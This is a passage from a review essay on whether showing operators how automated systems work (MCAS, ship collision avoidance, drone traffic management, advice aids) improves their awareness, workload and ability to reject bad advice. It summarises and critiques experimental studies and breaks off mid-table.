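One disaster is also weak evidence of how often hiding a function is a mistake, because investigators study the hidden functions that kill people, while the ones that work for decades attract no attention. The case does show that designers can be badly wrong about whether a function is safe to hide. According to Skraaning and colleagues, Boeing had presumed that MCAS was fail-safe and would never need human intervention. Yet Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots responding within three seconds.

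Boeing's best defence is that pilots did not need to know the cause, because the existing checklist would stop any runaway stabiliser. The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight showed that this could work. But the checklist was a poor safeguard against MCAS, which behaved differently from an ordinary runaway and disabled the switch that pilots expected to stop one.

### A condition both sides could accept

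The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because both could accept hiding a function only if its failure never requires the operator to act. Information is useful to an operator only if it could change what she does, so a display meant to support her decisions doesn't need to show a function that never requires one. Wanting to spare her attention is also no reason to hide a failure that she must correct.

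A rough calculation shows how strict the rule needs to be. Let *p* be the chance on a given trip that the function fails in a way the operator could correct if she knew about it, *L* the harm she would prevent, and *c* the cost to her of having the information on display. Showing the function is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *c*

If *p* is zero, the display has drawbacks but no benefit. But when *L* is the loss of an airliner and everyone on board, even a very small *p* can justify a display. Much of the disagreement about a particular system is therefore about *p*, which engineers have to estimate before they have much experience of how the system fails.

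The burden on operators also depends on when the information appears. A signal that comes on only after a failure adds almost no burden on ordinary trips. Designers can therefore hide what a function is doing and still report when it has stopped working.

**Stability control** largely meets the condition if it fails by switching off. The driver then has an ordinary car, which she already knows how to drive, and she doesn't have to take over anything in the middle of a bend. She is still less protected in the next skid, so it helps her to know that the system is off. NHTSA's 2006 proposal for the safety standard covered a warning lamp for malfunctions and a switch for turning the system off. So even this standard example of hidden automation hides only its moment-to-moment work, and drivers can still know that it exists and when it has failed.

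If stability control braked the wrong wheel on a dry, straight road, the driver would have to correct the car's path at once, without knowing why it had swerved. The system is safe to hide from drivers only as long as engineers can prevent such failures, for example by making it switch itself off when its sensor readings make no sense.

The original MCAS fails the test because a single bad sensor could make it act wrongly, again and again, until a pilot stopped it. A failure light alone would not have solved the problem, because the computers could accept a false reading from a damaged or miscalibrated sensor as valid. The system would have had to compare the two sensors to detect and report such a fault.

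The redesigned MCAS comes much closer. If the sensors disagree, it shuts down, and the crew can continue without it. But if the aircraft detects an electrical failure in one sensor, MCAS keeps working with the other, so a false reading from that second sensor could still set it off. The FAA considers two such failures on one flight extremely improbable, and even then MCAS would push the nose down only once, leaving the pilots in control. In practice, "never" in the rule has to mean something like "so rarely, and with such limited effects, that a crew that responds slowly will still be safe."

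Before anyone relies on a designer's confidence that operators will never need to intervene, engineers have to show that it is justified by analysing and testing the whole system, including the people who use it. The international panel that reviewed the MAX's certification found that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*.

The ship's collision-avoidance system does not meet the condition. A false radar echo can make it turn towards shallow water or into another vessel's path, and the officer ashore may be the only one who can stop it. Engineers could reduce that risk by requiring a second sensor to confirm each echo, but the system would then ignore a small boat that only the radar had detected. As long as either error could require her to step in, she needs to see what the system is responding to.

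## Whether transparency improves understanding, and what it costs in workload

Showing the officer ashore what her ship's collision-avoidance system is responding to helps only if it improves her understanding, and reading the extra information may take attention she needs elsewhere. Researchers have tested both points in simulators, with ships' displays and with robots. Their results are hard to compare because they have used "understanding" to mean at least three things.

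### Awareness, knowledge and the feeling of having understood

The *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique* (SAGAT) measures an operator's awareness of the present situation. Researchers freeze a simulation at intervals, ask the operator what is happening, what it means and what will come next, and score her answers against the true state of the simulation. For example, they might blank a ship officer's screen in the middle of a turn and ask which vessel the ship is avoiding.

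An operator can answer correctly without knowing the system. She may have read the label "head-on" just before the screen went blank, and have no idea how the system would class a vessel slightly further to the left. To test her knowledge, the researcher would need to ask her to predict what the system would do, with the display switched off.

Asking an operator how well she understood a situation measures how well she feels she understood it. The *Situational Awareness Rating Technique* (SART) is a questionnaire of this kind, in which operators rate the demands on their attention, how much attention they had available and how well they understood the situation.

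| What the researcher measures | Example of a question | What else could produce a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the present situation | Which vessel is the ship avoiding now? | A label she has just read |
| Knowledge of the system | How would it class a vessel 10 degrees off the bow? | A lucky guess |
| Feeling of having understood | How well did you understand the situation? | Misplaced confidence |

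Measures of confidence and knowledge can give different results. The new car owners whom Carney and colleagues followed became much more confident over six months, but their knowledge of adaptive cruise control improved only slightly, if at all.

### Seventeen studies of what operators see

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched three databases for experiments that compared more and less transparent automation in safety-critical work. They screened 1,575 papers and kept 17, the oldest from 2014. About half concerned military tasks, such as supervising uncrewed aircraft.

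Nine of the 17 studies measured situation awareness. Five found an improvement on at least one measure, the others found no effect, and none found a decline. One study used both SAGAT and SART and found an improvement only with SAGAT. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. If so, participants in that study became more aware of the situation but no more confident in their awareness.

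Only two studies found that transparency increased workload, and neither increase is easy to interpret. In one, people looked longer at a display with more symbols, which shows that they were processing more information but not that they were under strain. In the other, participants reported higher workload on the *NASA Task Load Index* (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that covers mental, physical and time demands, performance, effort and frustration. The increase came mainly from the physical demand rating, and the experimenters thought participants might have counted the extra reading as physical work. The other studies that reported workload results found no change or a reduction.

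Showing an operator the reason for an automated system's action can save her enough effort to offset the effort of reading it. Without it, she may try to work out the reason herself, which requires keeping several facts in mind. Some experiments may also have been too small to detect a modest increase in workload. The studies had between 10 and 176 participants, and finding no significant difference in a small group does not show that the extra information added no workload.

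The results for performance were mostly favourable too. No study that measured decision accuracy found a decline, and several found that people were better at accepting good proposals and rejecting bad ones. Response times fell more often than they rose. Five studies measured awareness, workload and performance together, and three of them contained experiments in which some aspect of performance improved while awareness and workload stayed the same or improved.

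The effect on awareness seems to have depended on the kind of information. Operators supervising uncrewed aircraft had better awareness when the display showed each aircraft's past, present or projected flight path. In another experiment, a robot reported to its operator that it had detected an obstacle and was turning away from it. Adding that the turn was to avoid a collision made no difference to awareness, presumably because the operator had already guessed the reason.

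Decisions improved most clearly in the six studies in which people judged an automated system's proposals, but only one of these measured awareness, and it was the one in which SAGAT and SART disagreed. In another six studies, participants only watched the automation, and the effect on awareness was unclear. The results were somewhat better in the five studies in which people supervised a system and had to step in or take over.

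Twelve of the 17 studies tested people who were not experts in the task, often students. Novices may gain more from an explanation than experienced operators who could have worked out the reason themselves, or they may gain less because they do not know what the symbols imply.

### Navigators and a collision-avoidance system

None of the 17 studies involved ships. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues ran an experiment that did, reported in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance* (2024). They asked 34 navigators to interpret the output of an automatic system that avoids collisions and groundings, a situation close to that of the officer ashore.

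The researchers prepared 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity and used four levels of transparency, which differed in how much the display showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and the data it was using. Five navigators had helped develop the interface in workshops, according to *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the thesis that includes this experiment.

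More transparent displays improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their workload. Complex traffic reduced awareness, increased workload and made navigators slower to understand the system's decisions, whichever display they had. The exception was comprehension, the second of Endsley's three levels of awareness: with more transparent displays, navigators understood the system's reasoning well even in complex traffic. This matters because officers can probably work out an avoidance manoeuvre themselves when only one other vessel is nearby, but they most need help when there are several and turning away from one may bring them closer to another.

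However, navigators took longer to understand what the system had decided and planned to do when the display also showed the system's reasoning. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore warn developers to be careful about using such displays where time is critical.

Comprehension may have slowed without increasing workload because the navigators could take the time they needed. An operator who sets her own pace can read an explanation without hurrying, so it takes her some seconds but adds little strain. If she has a deadline, she must read faster, skip part of the explanation or neglect something else. Suppose the reasoning takes an extra 15 seconds to read. That is a small part of the few minutes the officer has for one turn, but if four of her ships turn at about the same time, she spends a minute reading explanations.

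The experiment is the best evidence that the officer would benefit from seeing her system's reasoning, since the participants were navigators and the task was realistic. But it is evidence about awareness, and a navigator who understands why the system is turning away from one vessel may not have learned how it would treat the next. The participants also didn't have to take over a ship from the system to interpret its decisions.

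### Army aviators and an extra panel

A US Army study, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict these results. The researchers concluded that transparent displays increased workload and reduced situation awareness. They recommend hiding the automation's workings by default during demanding flight operations, and showing them mainly in training or when a pilot asks.

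The participants were 24 qualified Army aviators with an average of 2,590 flight hours. They performed four tasks at once on a single screen, in a simulation that copies the demands of a cockpit without looking much like one. They had to:

- press a button when one of four lights came on, within five seconds;
- listen for their call sign and tune a radio as instructed;
- keep a drifting circle on a target with a joystick;
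- pump fuel between tanks to keep two of them near a set level.

The automation could take over any of these tasks and performed them about as well as a novice or slightly better. A computer model estimated the pilot's workload from the tasks under way. When the estimate rose above an upper threshold, the system selected a task to automate, and when it fell below a lower threshold, the system selected a task to return to the pilot.

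Each pilot flew four ten-minute sessions, which combined two displays with two ways of transferring a task:

| | Voluntary transfer | Forced transfer |
|---|---|---|
| **Transparent display** | A panel shows the workload estimate and thresholds. The system suggests a change and the pilot decides | The same panel, but the system makes the change itself |
| **Opaque display** | There is no panel. A switch changes colour to suggest a change and the pilot decides | There is no panel, and the system makes the change itself |

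Vogl and colleagues measured workload with ratings, task scores, heart activity and pupil size, and awareness with SAGAT, SART and eye tracking. In their main workload result, the choice of display accounted for roughly 35% of the variation in a combined workload measure, after setting aside steady differences between pilots (η² = 0.35). The corresponding effect size for awareness was 0.29. In their summary, they describe workload as higher with the transparent display, and comprehension and projection as better with the opaque one.

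The detailed results in the same report do not fit that summary. The figures below are the report's means for the four conditions, averaged over the two ways of transferring a task. The last column gives the report's test result for each measure, corrected for the number of tests.

| Measure | Opaque display | Transparent display | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rated after the session (0–100) | 61.4 | 61.0 | No |
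| Workload rated during the session (1–10) | 5.2 | 5.3 | No |
| Increase in pupil size over rest | 9.3% | 5.6% | No |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Score for responding to the lights | 65.2 | 67.5 | Yes |
| SAGAT comprehension (0–1) | 0.78 | 0.70 | Yes |
| SAGAT projection (0–1) | 0.29 | 0.63 | Yes |
| SART understanding of the situation (1–7) | 4.3 | 4.4 | No |

Pilots did not report more workload with the transparent display, and measures of their pupils and heart activity showed no increase either. Two task measures differed significantly, and pilots did better on both with the transparent display. The report treats good performance on these measures as a sign of low workload, so by its scoring, these results suggest that workload was lower with the transparent display.

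The results for awareness are mixed. Comprehension was better with the opaque display, as the summary states, but projection was more than twice as good with the transparent one. The report's conclusion says transparency supports projection, which contradicts the summary.

If the table's labels for the two displays were swapped by mistake, correcting them would bring the task scores and projection into line with the summary, but comprehension would then be better with the transparent display. With either labelling, the opaque display is better at only one of comprehension and projection.

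### What could explain the Army result

Vogl and colleagues attribute the reversal to the demands of multitasking, since a panel gives the pilot one more thing to scan. This is plausible, but pilots responded slightly better to the simulation's lights when they had the panel, even though a light went out after five seconds and a pilot studying the workload graph could miss it.

The panel was also unusual. It showed the system's estimate of the pilot's workload and the thresholds for transferring tasks, which explain when the automation would act. It did not help her tune the radio or balance the fuel, and it was separate from the displays for those tasks. It also let her adjust, to some extent, how the automation made its decisions. The two displays therefore differed in both the information and the control they gave the pilot, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

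The statistical method is a more likely source of the contradiction. Vogl and colleagues reduced ten workload measures to seven composites, called *principal components*, before testing for a difference. Each component is a weighted sum of the original measures. Its sign is arbitrary because reversing all the weights gives an equally valid component, so a high score does not necessarily mean high workload. A test on these components can show that the measures differed between displays without showing which display imposed more workload. Using the workload measures, a classifier correctly identified which display a pilot had used in 97% of cases, but this also shows only that the measures differed.

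The fall in comprehension is harder to dismiss, and it depended on who transferred the tasks. When pilots did, comprehension was nearly the same with either display, at 0.85 for the opaque one and 0.82 for the transparent one. When the system did, comprehension was 0.70 with the opaque display and 0.57 with the transparent one. One sample comprehension question was which tasks had been automated in the previous round. A pilot can easily remember transferring a task herself, but she has to notice a transfer made by the system. Perhaps some pilots missed these transfers because they were looking at the panel.

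That question concerns what the automation did, not how it chose. The example question for projection is how many seconds remain until the next request for a workload rating, which is even less relevant to understanding the automation. The study therefore provides mixed evidence about awareness and almost none about the pilots' knowledge of the system. The researchers could have tested whether the panel improved that knowledge by asking pilots which task the system would take over next and why.

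Pilots did not feel they understood more, either. In addition to giving the SART ratings in the table, they rated their understanding of the automation itself at about 5 out of 7 with both displays.

These results support letting pilots agree to a transfer where possible, because comprehension was much better when they did, whichever display they had. The results do not justify the other half of the recommendation, which is to make opaque displays the default for demanding flights.

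### What controllers and drone experts want to see

Air traffic controllers may soon face the Army pilots' problem on a larger scale. Engineers expect drone traffic to be highly automated, since there will be too many drones for people to guide individually. Someone would still have to supervise the system near airports, where drones share the sky with crewed aircraft.

Zou and Borst (2026), in *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, divided what such a supervisor might see into three kinds. *Operational transparency* shows what the system is doing with the traffic and what it predicts will happen. *Domain transparency* shows the limits that apply to both people and machines, such as a drone's remaining range. *Engineering transparency* shows how the algorithm arrives at its solution. They designed 20 pieces of information covering the three kinds, with visual prototypes,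 and surveyed air traffic controllers and drone experts about them.

The participants considered transparency essential for managing drone traffic, especially when the automation fails. In normal operations they generally preferred operational transparency to engineering transparency. This preference makes sense because a controller watching dozens of drones mainly needs to know where they are going. The search method behind the routes matters more when a route looks wrong.

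If an operator sees the algorithm's workings only after something has gone wrong, she must learn to read them when she has the least time. She may not even know that something has gone wrong, like a ship's officer whose system presents a false echo as certain.

Zou and Borst describe an earlier European project, ARTIMATION, in which controllers chose among three displays for resolving conflicts between aircraft. The first showed only the proposed solution, the second added a heat map of the routes the algorithm had considered, and the third explained the solution and its alternatives step by step. The controllers preferred the first because of time pressure. They wanted the explanations hidden by default but available.

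Operators' preferences indicate which displays they will tolerate, and they may not use a display they dislike. But preferences don't measure what operators would understand. A controller might prefer the plain solution and miss errors that the heat map would have revealed, or ask for an explanation and then misread it.

Zou and Borst discuss an example of how design can reduce the effort of reading a display. A display can show a drone's remaining endurance as a battery symbol, or as an ellipse on the map that encloses everywhere the drone can fly and still reach its destination. The controller has to estimate from the battery symbol whether a detour is too long, but she can see on the map whether the new route stays inside the ellipse. Both designs contain much the same information, but an experiment on "transparency" might find that one increases workload and the other doesn't.

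### Watching a robot with its workings on show

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, at the University of Bath, came closer to testing knowledge of a system. In *What Does the Robot Think?*, they looked for ways to make a robot easier to understand by exposing how it selects its actions.

*Improving robot transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) tested a real-time display of a robot's decision-making on *naive observers*, people who had not been told how the robot worked. Someone who sees a robot stop and turn may think it is lost, broken or looking for something. The display shows which part of its plan the robot is carrying out, which can help the observer choose between these guesses. Observers who saw the display understood the robot substantially better.

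The doctoral thesis *Using Other Minds* extends this work to a robot that describes its internal state aloud. Either a visual display or a spoken account significantly improved observers' models of the robot's capabilities, intentions and purpose. The participants came from several countries and backgrounds, so the effect does not seem limited to one kind of observer. Speech leaves the eyes free, which could help a driver or pilot, but it competes with radio calls and alarms.

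But the observers' models remained poor. Accuracy did not exceed 59% in any of the experiments, on the thesis's own measure. An observer who does not know what a robot is for starts with almost no understanding of it, so even a modest display can help her a great deal and still leave her wrong about much of what the robot does.

That makes it hard to tell whether trained operators would improve as much. The ship's officer already knows that her system exists to avoid collisions, so a display telling her this would add nothing. But she has months to learn from what she sees, while a naive observer has only a short time with the robot.

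### Predicting a system and catching its errors

Even accurate knowledge of how a system decides may not help people notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, reports the best-known test of this, though its participants were not supervising machines. In a series of experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model.

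The model was a weighted sum of an apartment's features:

predicted price = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here the *x*s are features such as floor area and the number of bathrooms, and the *b*s are their weights. Some participants saw a "clear" model, with its weights displayed, and others saw a black box. The model used either two features or eight. Participants first guessed what price the model would predict for an apartment, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate.

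People who saw a transparent model with only two features were best at guessing its predictions, so by that test they best understood how it decided. But they did not follow its advice more closely than other participants did. When the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, people who could see its weights were less likely to correct it than people who could not.

Suppose a model adds a large sum for every bathroom. It will overprice a tiny apartment with three bathrooms. Someone who sees the model's weights can predict this error, but only if she notices that the apartment is unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that information overload led participants to miss such errors, since a participant busy checking the model's arithmetic may pay less attention to the apartment.

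The experiments used online participants and a simple model, so they do not show how trained operators would behave with a modern system. But they are a counterexample to the second claim in the case for transparency, that an operator with a better mental model will foresee the system's errors. A person can know the rule a system follows and still not notice a case that the rule does not fit.

### When understanding improved

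The most plausible explanation is that awareness improved when the display showed operators something they could not easily work out for themselves. A projected flight path provided such information, but a robot's statement that it was turning to avoid a collision did not. This would also explain why the navigators' comprehension held up in complex traffic, where it is harder to guess which vessel the system is avoiding.

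Where the information appears probably matters as well. Van de Merwe and colleagues thought the benefits of transparency depended partly on how well designers had built the new information into the displays operators already used for their main task, citing a reactor experiment in which separate displays brought no clear benefit. The panel in the Army study was also separate, though that study's mixed results have other possible explanations. On the ship, their view would favour marking the dangerous vessel on the radar picture over describing it in a window to one side.

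Operators also need time to take in the information, which slowed the navigators' comprehension. None of these studies shows convincingly that a well-designed display overloads people, but few of them put operators under enough time pressure for a few seconds of reading to matter.

These conditions apply to awareness. There is less evidence that a display gives operators lasting knowledge of the system. The Bath researchers tested observers' mental models of a robot, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people could predict a pricing model's output. Neither group studied operators who had used a transparent display for months and then had to work without it.

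### Purpose and method in a single score

None of these studies separately tested whether operators knew what a system was for (Lyons's intentional model) or how it reached its decisions (the analytical model). The Bath thesis comes closest to measuring the intentional model, but its accuracy score also covers the robot's capabilities, so an observer could score higher by learning only what the robot can do.

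The apartment experiments tested only the analytical model, since participants already knew that the system's purpose was to estimate prices. The navigators' comprehension scores also concerned the system's reasoning, but only about the traffic in front of them, and their displays disclosed some of that reasoning. In the Army study, the transparent panel disclosed part of the system's rule for deciding when to act, but the sample questions did not cover it.

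Zou and Borst note that the SAT model does not explicitly cover how an automated system makes decisions, although users may want to know this when the system behaves unexpectedly. Eight of the 17 studies in the 2022 review based their displays on the SAT model, so their participants may have learned little about the general method behind the decisions they saw. When Zou and Borst asked participants to group the 20 pieces of information themselves, the groups closely matched their taxonomy. Controllers and drone experts evidently distinguish what a system is doing from how its algorithm works, so it should be possible to question them about each.

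Trust questionnaires have had mixed success in separating purpose from process. The *Trust of Automated Systems Test*, which the Army researchers used, was meant to cover purpose, process and performance. But when people's answers were analysed, the questions fell into only two groups, one about the system's performance and one about how well people felt they understood it. Yamani and colleagues did separate purpose from process in a different questionnaire, but it too measured attitudes, not knowledge.

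## Whether transparency helps operators accept good advice and refuse bad advice

In Mercado and colleagues' experiment on planning for uncrewed vehicles, fuller displays led people to accept more of the good plans and refuse more of the bad ones. Later experiments have often found that transparency helps people accept good advice, but seldom that it helps them refuse bad advice, which is a large part of a supervisor's job.

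### Telling good judgement from agreement

Suppose a new display raises the share of good advice that an operator accepts from 80% to 95%. She may have become better at recognising good advice, or she may be accepting more advice of every kind. Researchers use *signal detection theory* to separate the two. It starts from two rates:

- the *hit rate*, *H*, is the share of right advice that she accepts;
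- the *false-alarm rate*, *F*, is the share of wrong advice that she accepts.

Her *correct rejection* rate, the share of wrong advice that she refuses, is 1 − *F*.

The theory assumes that each recommendation strikes her as more or less sound. Good advice seems sounder on average, but some bad advice looks convincing and some good advice doesn't. She accepts whatever passes a threshold. Two measures describe her decisions:

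*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* turns a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(0.50) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. *Sensitivity*, *d*′, is the distance between the average impressions that good and bad advice make on her. It is zero for someone who accepts both equally often. *Response bias*, *c*, describes her threshold, and is negative if she leans towards accepting. (Because *z* is infinite at exactly 0 or 1, researchers treat a perfect score as half a trial short of perfect.)

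In an invented example, the officer ashore must approve each turn before her ship makes it, and the system proposes the right turn 75 times in 100. Showing her the system's reasons raises *H* from 0.80 to 0.92 and lowers *F* from 0.40 to 0.36.

| Per 100 proposed turns | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Good turns accepted (out of 75) | 60 | 69 |
| Bad turns refused (out of 25) | 15 | 16 |
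| Correct decisions | 75 | 85 |
| Sensitivity, *d*′ | 1.09 | 1.76 |
| Response bias, *c* | −0.29 | −0.52 |

With the reasons, the officer's accuracy and sensitivity both improve a good deal, but nine of her ten extra correct decisions come from accepting good turns. She still approves nine of the 25 bad turns, only one fewer than before, and she leans further towards accepting. Without the reasons, she was right 75 times, the same as if she had approved every turn.

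Whether this result is good depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If refusing a good turn can lead to a collision, the nine extra acceptances may save lives. If the other ship would have kept clear anyway, they prevent little harm, and the company should care more about the nine bad turns that operators still accept. Accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight, so researchers have to report *H* and *F* separately to show what a display has achieved.

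### Two hundred missions with a fallible adviser

Shayne Loft and colleagues at the University of Western Australia have run a series of experiments on advice about uncrewed vehicles. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) describes one in which 131 students each completed 200 missions.

In each mission, the student chose which of two vehicles to send to a search area. The better choice depended on how soon each would arrive, how easily others might discover it and how much fuel it would use. Percentages showed how much each factor counted, and conditions along the route, such as rain, could change the figures. An aid called the Recommender proposed a vehicle, and the student had 25 seconds to accept it or choose the other.

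The aid was wrong in a quarter of the missions because it had left out a condition or miscalculated its effect. The students knew it could be wrong, and after each mission they learned whether it had been.

Each student completed 100 missions with each of two displays. The less transparent display showed how heavily the aid weighted arrival time, discovery and fuel. The more transparent one also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each factor. It included a bar graph of the aid's calculations, with a symbol for every condition they included. If the calculations left out rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the graph.

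About half the students also saw how confident the aid was. These are the averages for the 64 who did not:

| | Less transparent display | More transparent display |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Bad advice refused | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity, *d*′ | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| Response bias, *c* | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload rating (1–10) | 4.6 | 4.3 |
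| Trust rating (1–5) | 2.3 | 2.6 |

(One summary table in the paper has the hit rates for the two displays the wrong way round. The figures here come from its detailed table, which agrees with the text.)

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in refusing bad advice. Calculated from these rates, overall accuracy rose from about 82% to 86.5%, nearly all of it because operators accepted good advice more often. Trust also rose, although the aid was equally reliable with both displays.

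The extra information reduced effort without slowing anyone down, which is evidence against the concern that explanations overload people. In 20 practice missions without the aid, the students chose the right vehicle 82% to 84% of the time, so the aid with the less transparent display added little or nothing to their accuracy. Correct decisions took two to three seconds less with the aid than in practice, but by then the students also had more experience with the task.

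Every wrong recommendation involved an error that students using the more transparent display could find by comparing the graph with the map. The researchers also put harmless errors into a tenth of the good recommendations, so an error did not always mean that the advice was bad. A student who refused every recommendation with a visible error would still have accepted 90% of the good advice and refused all the bad, for an accuracy of 92.5%. The students accepted about as much of the good advice, but they also accepted more than a quarter of the bad. They probably had enough time, since their correct decisions took less than half of the 25 seconds on average.

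The graph may have made the aid's conclusion easier to follow than to check. When the aid failed to account for something, the student had to notice a missing symbol. The graph could still look complete, with a green outline around the vehicle the aid wrongly rated as better. A student who read the graph without going back to the map would have seen a clear argument for the wrong choice.

### How often the advice is wrong

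Bhaskara and colleagues found in 2021 that people managing several uncrewed vehicles refused less of the bad advice when the display was more transparent, according to a summary by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft. The more transparent display made people more willing to follow the aid and reduced their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell good advice from bad.

These results may differ partly because of how often operators expect the aid to be wrong. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) had participants use an aid that was right in either 65% or 90% of cases, and told them its reliability beforehand. With the less reliable aid, a more transparent display helped participants accept more good advice and refuse more bad advice. It did not stop them from accepting bad advice when the aid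 was more reliable.

Two experiments in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) used an aid that was right 80% of the time. In the first, the more transparent display raised the hit rate from 88% to 92% but brought no improvement in refusing bad advice or in sensitivity. These results suggest a pattern:

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | Refusal of bad advice with a more transparent display |
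|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | 37.5% | Rose from 55% to 81% |
| Gegoff and colleagues, less reliable aid | 35% | Rose |
| Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft | 25% | No significant change |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, first experiment | 20% | No significant change |
| Gegoff and colleagues, more reliable aid | 10% | No improvement |

The displays and tasks differed, so comparisons across rows are only suggestive. The two rows from Gegoff and colleagues are better evidence because they come from one experiment. The pattern also fits theories of attention that say people look at information when they expect it to be worth the effort. Checking an aid that is wrong 35% of the time will reveal an error 3.5 times as often as checking one that is wrong 10% of the time.

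Operators usually supervise systems that designers try to make far more reliable than 90%. A display of the system's reasoning may help operators least in catching errors when errors are rare, because they have learned that they will seldom find one. This resembles Bainbridge's last irony, that the most successful automation may need the most operator training.

The recommendation itself may discourage checking. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) point out that experiments usually present the extra information together with a recommendation, which may make people feel less that the decision is theirs. They suggest that operators might do better with the information alone. On the ship, the officer would then see which vessels are dangerous and how much room she has, and choose the turn herself.

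### Pressure and stakes

Operators often have less time than the students did, or other work to do. Loft's group tested time pressure in one experiment and an additional task that was not automated in another. In both, the more transparent display improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad, mostly by helping them accept good advice, and also made them more inclined to agree with the aid. But Tatasciore and colleagues conclude from this work that transparency does not make up for the accuracy people lose when they are hurried or busy.

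In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), some missions had higher financial stakes than others. Participants could pay to check the aid's advice with a calculator. On high-stakes missions, they used the calculator more, refused more of the bad advice and reported a higher workload.

A more transparent display did not make participants' decisions more accurate, but they used the calculator less and no longer spent extra time on high-stakes missions. Loft and colleagues count this as a benefit, which is fair if people reached the same accuracy with less work. But the calculator let participants check the aid independently, whereas a display of the aid's reasoning depends on the aid. The officer ashore would lose an important check if a clear explanation of a turn led her not to compare the radar with a second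 sensor.

High stakes also did not have an effect in every experiment. When Tatasciore and colleagues reduced students' bonuses more for errors on high-risk missions, they found no effect on how well the students judged advice.

### Telling operators how confident the system is

If operators rarely check because errors are rare, the system could show them when an error is more likely. The experiment with 131 students tested this too. For 67 students, the aid labelled each recommendation either "somewhat confident" or "highly confident". These students had learned that the labels meant 60% and 90%, and the labels were accurate.

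| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that was right | 60% | 90% |
| Good advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Bad advice refused | 74% | 64% |

The students clearly used the labels. They took longer over recommendations marked "somewhat confident" and refused more of them, good and bad alike. When the aid was highly confident, they accepted more of both. These effects cancelled out, so students who saw the labels judged advice no better overall than those who did not. Even with the more transparent display, which showed the aid's reasoning, students accepted more of the bad advice when the aid was highly confident.

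The labels may not have helped because even advice marked "somewhat confident" was right more often than wrong. A student who could not judge a recommendation therefore did best to accept it whatever the label. The labels could help only by prompting students to look more closely and find the errors, but students apparently became more doubtful without getting better at finding them.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft contrast this with a 2006 experiment in which McGuirl and Sarter gave pilots advice about ice forming on an aircraft in flight. Pilots who saw the system's confidence at each moment were less likely to follow wrong advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But the system's low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot could do well by refusing all of it. Some pilots reported doing this, which meant they also refused the low-confidence advice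 that was right.

Results from other tasks are also mixed. Bartlett and McCarley showed people an aid's confidence as a percentage, odds or a rating, and found that none of these helped them judge whether an image had more blue or orange dots. Wiczorek and Manzey found that alarms with an intermediate level, such as "potentially too high", worked better than alarms with only two states. Their participants were also doing a second task, and Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft suggest that busy people may depend more on a signal for when to look.

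A system can calculate its confidence only from the information it has. If it classifies a false radar echo as a vessel dead ahead, it may report high confidence in turning away. The students' results suggest that the officer would then be more likely to approve the turn.

### Advice on which way to turn a ship

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) tested advice in a simplified version of the officer's task. Students steered a ship on a screen while another approached, and an aid called Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. The students had learned that the regulations favour turning right to pass behind the other ship, but sometimes a left turn was better because it gave more room or kept the ship closer to its course.

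In a 2020 study with an earlier version of Caskade, people often refused correct advice to turn left, apparently because it broke the rule. Pharmer and colleagues changed the algorithm to weigh the regulations along with safety and efficiency, and explained this to 72 students before they began. The students followed 61% of the correct advice to turn left, compared with 48% in the earlier study. Pharmer and colleagues attribute the increase to the explanation, since someone who knows that the algorithm takes the rule into account can assume there is a reason when its advice breaks the rule.

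That is plausible, but the researchers compared separate studies and had also changed the algorithm, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement. The students also barely distinguished good advice from bad. They followed 72% of Caskade's correct recommendations to turn and 68% of its wrong ones, a *d*′ of about 0.1. They followed less of the wrong advice than people in the earlier study, who followed 85% of it, but each student saw only four wrong recommendations, so the figures for bad advice are imprecise.

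In a second experiment, all 56 students received the explanation, and some also saw Caskade's confidence in each recommendation as a percentage. Pharmer and colleagues made Caskade's errors and its confidence depend on how hard it was to tell which turn was safer.

| Difficulty | Confidence shown | Advice that was right | Advice that students followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
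| Medium | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| High | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

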